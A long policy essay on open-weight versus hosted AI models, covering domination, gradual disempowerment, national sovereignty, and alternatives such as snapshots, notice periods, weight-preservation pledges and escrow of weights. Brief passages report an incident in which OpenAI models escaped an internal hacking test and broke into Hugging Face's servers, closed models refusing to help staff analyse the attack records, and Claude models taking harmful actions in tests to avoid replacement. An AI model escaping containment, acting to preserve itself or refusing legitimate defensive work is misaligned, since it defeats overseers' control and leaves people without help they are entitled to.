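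Open weights could weaken criticism of AI providers, because the people best able to run their own models are often those who would notice a hidden restriction and know how to object. If all of them had stopped using Claude, fewer people might have read as far as page 13 of Fable 5's documentation. But people who leave sometimes still object. Nathan Lambert, who has built open models, was among the plan's harshest critics.

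The threat to leave is also weaker if open models fall far behind. Lambert warns that the freedom to customize an open model may then not matter. danielms, who works for a company that serves open models, writes in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that the leading laboratories' internal models are far ahead of open ones and that the gap is probably widening. The hospital can't buy those internal models, so they don't affect its choice today, but they may once the laboratories release them or use them to build better products.

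### Depending on a kind master

The philosopher Pettit helped revive the republican idea of liberty. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) explains this idea with the case of a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave will probably adjust his behavior to avoid that.

Pettit calls this condition domination. In his definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they

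- can interfere in some of the other's choices,
- can do so whenever they like, and
- won't have to answer for it.

By this definition, the first novelist was already in a weak position during the year when nothing changed. She still depended on her provider, so she might reasonably have wanted a copy of the model even if she had no complaints.

Domination comes in degrees, depending on how far a provider can act with impunity and how important the affected choice is. Protests led Anthropic to drop its hidden limits within two days, so it couldn't act with complete impunity. A student who doesn't speak and relies on a model as an interpreter has much more to lose than a novelist who uses one for comments on her work and can still write without it.

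Interference can also be welcome. Hamilton cites Pettit's example of an alcoholic who thanks someone for locking up the drinks. Similarly, a host doesn't dominate a man with bipolar disorder who asks for a crisis filter that he can't switch off. A government that halts a model doesn't necessarily dominate anyone either, if it must give its reasons and answer to courts. The June 12 order came closer to domination, because it gave no details of the danger and took effect immediately.

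A dominated person can escape, or can gain enough power to hold the other party accountable. Pettit calls that power "antipower". A copy of the weights only makes escape possible, because the novelist can keep using the old model but can't use it to hold Alibaba accountable for the next one. Accountability was the most common demand in the #keep4o posts.

One person's escape from a provider's control can also expose others to domination. For example, an intruder with an uncorrected model can interfere with a hospital whenever he likes and may never be held accountable.

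### Why institutions have needed people

Companies pay attention to customers because they want their money, and governments need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if AI made people unnecessary for most of this. Their argument has five main steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will.
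2. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because the systems can't run without human work and cooperation.
3. AI does more and more of the work, and organizations that delegate to it outcompete those that don't.
4. As institutions come to need people less, people's votes, strikes and purchases lose force.
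5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for example when a company uses its economic power to change laws and public opinion.

Wages are the main link between people and what the economy produces. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. People can buy coffee because they earn wages and because other people are paid to grow, ship and brew it. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

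Harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an idea circulating without human believers. AI can also offer patience and affection that people struggle to find elsewhere, which gives them a reason to let it into their lives.

Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and replacing them with machines would remove that check.

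People as a whole could lose influence, perhaps irreversibly, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks. In a mild version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In a severe one, they can no longer afford land, energy and other necessities.

This forecast depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. If AI remained much worse than people at nursing or policing, hospitals and governments would still need nurses and police officers.

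### Which steps open weights could interrupt

Kulveit and colleagues write about AI in general, but their argument can also serve as a test of what open weights would change.

| Step toward disempowerment | Would open weights interrupt it? |
|---|---|
| People and firms depend on a few AI providers | Largely, for those who can run a model or choose among hosts |
| A few companies' models influence what people read and believe | Partly, because others can retrain a model, though many users keep the default |
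| Employers replace workers with AI | No, and cheaper models may speed this up |
| Competition punishes firms that keep people in charge | No |
| States live on taxes from AI profits instead of wages | No |
| Machines replace officials and soldiers who could refuse an order | No, and the developer can no longer refuse to serve the state either |

The clearest benefit of open weights is less dependence on a few companies. They could also support AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, one of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose. If a tenant uses an AI delegate to negotiate with a large landlord, she needs to know that nobody has secretly changed its instructions in the landlord's favor. A model she controls is easier to trust, but a delegate can't restore the bargaining power of workers whose labor is no longer needed.

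Open weights do not reduce an employer's incentive to replace workers, because a business may save on wages whether it buys AI labor from a provider or runs it on its own servers. According to Lambert, open models lower the price of AI at a given level of ability and could eventually let nearly every business build agents for its own field. Customers would gain from that, but some employees could lose their jobs sooner.

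Lambert also expects open models to slow the most advanced work by cutting closed laboratories' profits, which leaves those laboratories less to invest. That would give society more time to adapt. So open weights could spread existing AI faster while delaying stronger systems, and nobody has measured which effect matters more for people's influence.

Having the same weights also doesn't give people equal power. Suppose the novelist's laptop writes 20 tokens a second, while a company runs the same model on 1,000 servers that each write 5,000. The company produces 5 million tokens a second, 250,000 times as many as the novelist. The company would also have been the richer customer of a hosted service, so the release did not create this inequality. But a provider could have limited the company's use or refused to serve it, whereas after a release the company needs only machines and electricity.

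A government can also copy a model onto thousands of servers to read its citizens' messages. One journalist's copy of the same model is a poor defense against this, though it could help her study the model's weaknesses or work without a service that the government watches.

### Owning and renting

In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the startup Reflection AI compares hosted models to renting and open weights to owning. He cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that three providers account for about 88% of US companies' use of models through APIs in finished products. A fault, outage or policy change at one provider could therefore disrupt thousands of businesses at once. In the industry letter of July 2026, Microsoft and its co-signatories similarly credit open-source software with giving American organizations "institutional sovereignty".

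An incident that month supports Kostanyan's argument. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. When the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack, leading closed models refused to analyze the records because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. A closed provider could have approved them for a less restricted model, but even a short wait for approval matters during an attack.

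Foreign governments also fear that an angry American president would switch off public services that depend on US closed models, according to Dean Ball in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an interview from before he joined OpenAI. Fable 5's shutdown in June made that fear easier to understand. Ball called open weights "the insurance policy" against government control of AI.

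Access to open weights doesn't make a country self-sufficient. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* warns that careless adoption of Chinese open models "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Europe also has only 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 75% in the United States. The centre wants European governments to use some of the roughly €2 trillion they spend on purchases each year to support European open-weight developers, without being required to buy open models where closed ones are clearly better.

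*Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) explains how the new dependency could develop. A government can keep a downloaded model forever, but it also needs chips, cloud services, trained engineers and, eventually, a newer model. If all of these come from China, switching suppliers becomes more expensive every year. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of DeepSeek's model running on Huawei's chips. The government retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure, so both its reliance on Chinese technology and its relationship with the United States limited its choices.

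Sharma compares this with telephone networks. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in financing to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had to divide a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. In the United States, the approved cost of removing Chinese equipment from rural networks has reached $4.98 billion. Sharma notes that nobody has publicly confirmed Chinese state espionage through a Huawei back door. China had power because customers had to return to it for supplies.

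Releasing weights can increase a developer's influence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that releasing them lets a company with few chips of its own use the computing capacity others have built. Moonshot gives up control of each copy of its K3 model, but more engineers learn to work with its models and may choose its next model.

The comparison with telephone networks is weakest for the weights themselves. Moonshot can't disable a copy of K3 on a disconnected server, and Sharma thinks a ministry could still move to an American model within months. A hosted American service can be shut down overnight, while dependence on Chinese releases would take years to build up and would mainly affect which models a country can use next. Switching from the hosted service to Chinese releases therefore helps a country that fears a sudden loss of service more than one that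 needs the newest models for defense. The novelist loses nothing by switching, because he doesn't want the next release.

### Ball's objection

Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote a post about open weights on July 17, 2026, the day after Moonshot unveiled K3. He suspected that people who want AI to develop faster like open-weight models because such models are "effectively ungovernable", and that they hope to make AI as a whole ungovernable too. onusoz (2026) copied the post in full.

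His main complaints were economic. He argued that open models discourage investment in AI and could lead to "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He also wrote that he might accept the release of models as risky as K3, though he expected later ones to be noticeably dangerous.

Stout (2026) answers in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a cheap, widely available product doesn't need a state to supply it. Linux, a free operating system, became the basis of Android and much of the cloud industry, and companies earned money from what they built around it. But that precedent may not hold for a product as expensive to develop as an AI model. In the Interconnects interview, Lambert pointed out that no company has ever given away something that cost a trillion dollars to make. If private funding ran out and governments paid for open models instead, people would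 depend less on companies and more on the state for new ones.

Stout also argues that Ball's position is inconsistent, because if the best closed models are far better than open ones, customers will keep paying for them and investment will continue. But a laboratory's lead can be valuable and still be too short to pay for the next model. If a lead earns $1 billion a month, shortening it from eight months to four cuts its total earnings from $8 billion to $4 billion. Lambert agrees with Ball about the effect on investment but welcomes it, because it would reduce the laboratories' concentration of power.

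Stout says that governments should police services instead of model files. A provider can see fake accounts, payments and suspicious patterns of requests, so it can often stop abuse more easily than anyone else. Policing services works for hosted models and large hosts, but not for someone running a small model at home. Calling K3 "effectively ungovernable" is therefore an exaggeration, because it usually runs on a large host's servers, but the phrase is fairly accurate for a model running on a laptop.

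Ball's two descriptions of open weights concern the same property. If no government can take a model away, none can stop critics or criminals from using it. People will see this as insurance if they mainly fear a bad government and as a hazard if they mainly fear dangerous strangers. Ball's move to OpenAI doesn't show that he changed his mind, because he was already worried in the interview about models becoming cheap commodities.

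Many people in this dispute have money at stake. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of acting as a "duopoly" that wants the government to eliminate open competitors. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that Sacks reportedly holds nearly 500 stakes in companies with ties to AI. Kostanyan's employer develops open-weight models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow.

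### Whom a copy frees

"People" gain different things from open weights depending on whether the word means individuals, organizations, countries or the public as a whole.

| Who | What open weights can give them | What remains in other hands |
|---|---|---|
| An individual with a capable machine | A tool that nobody else can change | The next model, and what other people do with their copies |
| An individual who uses a host | A choice of companies | The settings, and whether anyone still offers the model |
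| An organization | Bargaining power, and work that a provider's rules would block | Chips, and successors to the model |
| A country | Public services that no foreign provider can switch off | Much of the hardware, and often the next release |
| The public as a whole | More competition, and models that outsiders can examine | The decision whether each copy stays in use |

Open weights can give an institution more control over its model while leaving the people who work there or rely on it as dependent as before. Stallman argued that free software on a server frees the operator, not its users, and the same applies to any institution that runs its own model. A hospital that switches from a hosted service to running K3 itself no longer depends on a provider, but its nurses still use whatever model the hospital's managers choose. A welfare office that runs its own model is safe from foreign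 interference, but people who apply to it may be unable to find out why the model flagged them.

Citizens can lose a protection when their state does not depend on AI companies. Anthropic sought assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In the Interconnects interview, Lambert mentioned the worry that the military could take an open model and use it for any purpose. A license can forbid military use, but the Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that militaries used Meta's models despite such a term.

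A company's refusal to help with surveillance is an imperfect safeguard, since nobody elected its managers and they may change their minds. But when a government runs its own copy of a model, it doesn't need the company's consent, and citizens who object to surveillance have to rely on courts, legislators and officials willing to disobey. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could also replace many of those officials.

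## Other ways to keep a model's behavior stable

The novelist who runs the model on his laptop fears only a decision by Alibaba, so a copy that nobody can take back gives him more protection than he needs. Several other arrangements try to protect users from a provider while leaving someone able to correct or recall the model, and providers already use some of them.

### Snapshots and notice periods

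API customers can often choose between two kinds of model name. A dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a fixed snapshot. A name such as chat-latest refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to chat-latest on November 24, 2026, and recommends other models for finished products. The first novelist could protect herself by switching from the website to a writing program that sends her chapters to a dated snapshot.

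A snapshot keeps the weights the same, but the service around them can still change. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. A customer who adopts that version loses some control over the answers even if the model stays the same.

Snapshots also eventually become unavailable. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was available for 14 months. Anthropic gives each active model a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire the model. For Fable models, this date is one year after release. Fable 5's date is June 9, 2027, but a government order took the model offline three days after its launch.

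Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. Users of Claude Opus 3 got more than six months, but every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice. OpenAI promises six months, but only three for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews. It gave the original GPT-5 the full six months but the last GPT-4o snapshots only three.

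If a hospital needs 90 days to test a replacement but gets only 60 days' notice, it will have no approved model for a month. If the hospital fine-tuned an OpenAI model on its own notes, it loses the fine-tuned version on the same day as the original. A few customers may be able to keep a model running after its shutdown by renting dedicated capacity from OpenAI. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, so their customers may have more or less time than Anthropic's own customers.

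Advance notice that a model will be retired doesn't help much when no replacement behaves the same way. On OpenAI's developer forum, someone making a game warned that losing an image model might "break the visual identity" of the project.

The provider can revoke a snapshot and still correct its faults, though a correction conflicts with the promise not to alter it. If a snapshot misreads doses, the provider can add a filter, or publish a corrected snapshot and ask customers to switch. Some will delay, just as some holders of a downloaded model never install the new version, but the provider can set a date on which the faulty snapshot stops working.

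### Promises to keep old weights

Anthropic pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models that its own staff use significantly. Keeping the models available to users would cost far more, and the cost would grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

Anthropic's reasons included users' preferences for particular models and research on old ones. In tests, some Claude models had also taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. The company also considers it possible, though speculative, that retirement matters morally to the models themselves. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) objects to retirement partly for that reason, so storing the weights would not satisfy every critic.

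Anthropic has gone further for Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says paying subscribers can still use the model on claude.ai and others can request API access. The company has made no such promise for its other models and has retired seven more since then.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praises the pledge as going beyond anything seen at other AI laboratories, but notes that users still need a practical way to reach old models. A stored model gives the first novelist no comments unless Anthropic brings it back.

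The pledge lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company", so it may end if Anthropic goes bankrupt, when it would be most useful. It also names no outside body to check that the files still exist. Lify, an independent developer, made an even more modest request in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asking OpenAI to disclose whether it keeps or deletes the weights of retired models. Lify also proposed a review period before each major retirement, in which researchers and civil society could comment.

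### Access for vetted institutions

Providers sometimes give selected institutions access that the public doesn't get. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two tiers for approved defenders against cyberattacks, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. This access lets a security team do more with a model but does little to keep the model the same. The model names for both tiers end in "latest", so OpenAI can presumably switch those names to newer models.

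The provider or a government can also cut off vetted users. Anthropic's partners lost Mythos 5 in June along with everyone else, and general access resumed only after the government agreed, as Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.

An institution is better protected if it gets its own copy of the weights under a contract. The provider can't alter that copy, but it knows who has one and can ask every holder to install a correction or delete the model. Meta released its first Llama model this way in February 2023, giving the weights to researchers case by case. People soon began sharing unauthorized copies, and recalling Llama became as hopeless as if Meta had published it.

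The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of holders. If each of n institutions independently has a probability p of leaking the files in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, the chance is about 10% with ten institutions and 63% with a hundred. Contracts can therefore keep a model recallable only if few institutions have it.

### Publishing older models later

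A provider can also keep its newest model private and publish the weights of an earlier one. By then the provider has had months to find faults in the earlier model, and it has less to lose from competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI is the best-known example.

| Model | Launched | What Musk promised | When the weights came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | On March 11, 2024: within a week | March 17, 2024 |
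| Grok 2 | August 2024 | In February 2025: in the coming months | August 23, 2025 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | On August 23, 2025: in about six months | Apparently not by late November 2026 |

*Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5* (Dey, 2025) reported a promise to release Grok 3's weights. The release was due in February 2026, but anyone who had planned to switch from the hosted model to their own copy that month would apparently still have been waiting nine months later. Mozilla's ranking of leading models has a category for weights that developers have promised but, according to Mozilla, not released.

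A late release can also come with conditions. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, research and non-commercial use are free, but commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines and nobody may use the model to train other large models. The European Open Source AI Index found the finished model's weights, but no training code or information about the training data. xAI's download page, *Grok 2*, lists the size as about 500 GB, far too large for the novelist's laptop.

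Delaying a release reduces its risk more than its usefulness to people attached to the model. Suppose a provider publishes each model's weights a year after launch. Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so people could already have been downloading models of similar general ability for about eight months. The release would add little to what an attacker could do, unless the provider's model was unusually good at something dangerous. The first novelist, however, could not substitute another developer's model of equal ability. A year's delay would suit her well if her provider kept the hosted version running until it released the weights.

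Until the release date, the provider can break its promise and can correct or recall the model. Afterward it can do neither.

### Letting tests decide

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiered release. A provider might first host a new model, then let vetted institutions examine it, then allow other companies to host it under contract, and publish the weights only if tests at each stage went well. Until publication, the provider could move the model back a stage whenever someone found a fault.

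OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a smaller version in February 2019 and the largest that November. *Beyond the Binary* found in July 2025 that the industry had no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company could release a model that another would consider too dangerous. By then, Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends safeguards before release, but it is voluntary.

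Such tests determine which models people may download, so they protect a user only if her favorite model passes. In the earlier stages, she still depends on the provider or a host it has approved.

### Legal duties

A company can drop its own promise more easily than it can ignore a law. Under a 2019 EU directive on digital content and services, a company that makes a service more than slightly worse for a consumer must generally warn her in advance and let her cancel free of charge. It doesn't have to let her cancel if she can keep the unchanged version at no extra cost, which gives companies a small reason to offer that option.

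Cancelling does little to help someone who wants a particular model. Wu cites an argument that existing laws do not adequately address what people lose when a provider discontinues a model. A legislature could require providers to offer each model for, say, three years. Providers could still correct faults, and the legislature could repeal the requirement or suspend it for a dangerous model.

Any such law would need an exception for safety, like the one in OpenAI's notice policy, and providers would be tempted to apply it too broadly. A company that has run out of money also can't obey an order to keep its servers on, so the law would have to make someone else responsible.

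### Weights held by an independent body

Companies that depend on a supplier's software sometimes insist that the supplier deposit its source code with a neutral agent, an arrangement known as *escrow*. If the supplier fails or stops maintaining the program, the agent gives the code to its customers. Weights could go into a deposit of the same kind. A hypothetical scheme might work like this:

1. When the provider launches a model, it gives a trustee an encrypted copy of the weights, with the template, the system prompt and the software needed to run them.
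2. The trustee runs the copy and compares its answers with those of the hosted service, because a deposit that nobody has tried may not work.
3. The provider signs a license that lets approved hosts offer the model if it goes bankrupt or retires the model.
4. If either happens, the trustee gives the weights to those hosts, who must install corrections and must stop if the trustee tells them to.

The trustee could revoke this arrangement, but the provider could not. The trustee could also repeat the comparison every month to detect if the provider had quietly changed a model it had promised not to change.

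A trustee with many companies' models would attract thieves and might take bribes. A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 divides the encryption key among several trustees. If the key is a number k, the provider picks two more numbers, a and b, at random and calculates

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

It gives f(1) to one trustee, f(2) to another, and so on up to f(5). Any three of these points determine the curve, and so reveal k, which is f(0). Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two dishonest trustees learn nothing. (The real method does this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

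Suppose each of five trustees has a 5% chance of turning dishonest. The chance that at least three do, which is enough to leak the key, is only about 0.12%, compared with 5% if a single trustee held it. The same calculation applies to losing the key, since any three remaining trustees can rebuild it. The calculation assumes that the five act independently, which they wouldn't if one government could give orders to all of them, so they should be in different countries.

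### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Status | Protects from silent change? | From retirement? | From a government order? | From the provider's failure? | Can someone patch it for everyone? | Can someone recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated snapshot | In use | Mostly | Only while the provider supports it | No | No | Yes, with filters or a forced move | Yes |
| Notice period | In use | No | It gives time to prepare | No | No | Yes | Yes |
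| Pledge to keep weights | In use at Anthropic | No | Only if the provider offers the model again | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted access to a hosted model | In use | No | Sometimes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vetted holders with their own copies | Meta tried it in 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | If every holder cooperates | Yes, unless a copy leaks |
| Delayed release | In use, not always on time | After release | After release | Largely, after release | After release | Before release | Before release |
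| Release based on tests | Proposed, and partly in use | If the model passes | If the model passes | Largely, if it passes | If the model passes | Until publication | Until publication |
| Legal duty to keep offering a model | Hypothetical; the EU has a weaker duty | If the law forbids it | For the required period | No | Only if someone else must take over | Yes | Yes |
| Deposit, with release to approved hosts | Hypothetical; escrow exists for software | The trustee can detect it | Yes | Partly, with trustees and hosts abroad | Yes, if someone pays | Yes, through the hosts | Yes, unless a copy leaks |
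| Full open release | In use | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes | No | No |

Protection from a provider's decisions doesn't have to be irreversible. Depositing a model's weights can protect users if the provider retires the model or goes bankrupt, while leaving someone able to recall the model.

Protection from governments is harder to combine with recall. If a trustee can stop every host, a government with power over the trustee can force it to. Trustees abroad could refuse an American order, for example, but the United States could still forbid American hosts to run the model. A user who fears her own government needs copies that it cannot reach, but then a well-meaning government couldn't reach them either if the model turned out to be dangerous.

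### A bankrupt provider

Suppose a company with a popular writing model goes bankrupt, and 5,000 novelists still want to use it. A pledge to preserve the weights may end with the company. Under the deposit scheme, the trustees rebuild the key and a host starts offering the model. Bankruptcy is public record, so nobody has to judge whether the condition has been met.

The company's creditors may object, because the weights could be its most valuable asset and a buyer would pay less for a model that other companies are already allowed to offer. The license would therefore have to be binding before the company got into financial trouble, and the country's insolvency law would determine whether it survived a challenge.

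Someone also has to pay for the servers. If the model needs a machine that rents for $20 an hour, a year costs $175,200. That is about $35 for each of the 5,000 novelists, or $876 each if only 200 remain. The scheme could require a provider to set money aside for this before it runs into financial trouble.

A model is also harder to correct once its developer is gone. The host can add a filter or an instruction, but retraining the model takes people who understand it, and they may have moved to other jobs.

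The novelists no longer have to trust the company, but they do have to trust the trustees to have kept a working copy of the model and the host to run it unaltered. They also need a court that will uphold the license.

### A model retired because it was dangerous

A scheme that transfers every retired model to new hosts would also transfer a model that was retired because it helps people break into hospital networks. If the scheme exempts dangerous models, a provider that only wants to save money can avoid the transfer by calling its model dangerous.

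An independent panel would have to decide. The provider might have 30 days to show the panel its evidence. The panel could then send the model to hosts with extra filters, let only researchers study it, or keep it sealed. The panel would need experts who could test the model themselves, because otherwise it would have to rely on the provider's account.

The panel will sometimes be wrong. If it seals a harmless model, the first novelist loses her blunt comments until someone appeals. If it releases a dangerous one to hosts, the trustees can order them to stop hosting it, but that won't undo the damage to any hospital that intruders attacked in the meantime. Either decision can be reversed as long as no host has leaked the weights.

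Both novelists would have to trust the panel's judgment, and the one with the laptop would be worse off than he is now. If the panel sealed his model because of what intruders did with it, he would lose it too, even though he had only used it on his own chapters.

The scheme's rules would also have to define "dangerous". Break-ins harm people who never chose the model, but much of the alleged harm from GPT-4o was to its own users. If the definition included harm to users, the panel might have allowed GPT-4o only on hosts that routed conversations with users in crisis to another model, a condition that many of GPT-4o's supporters had already rejected. If the definition excluded it, the trustees would have had to pass the model on without any such condition.
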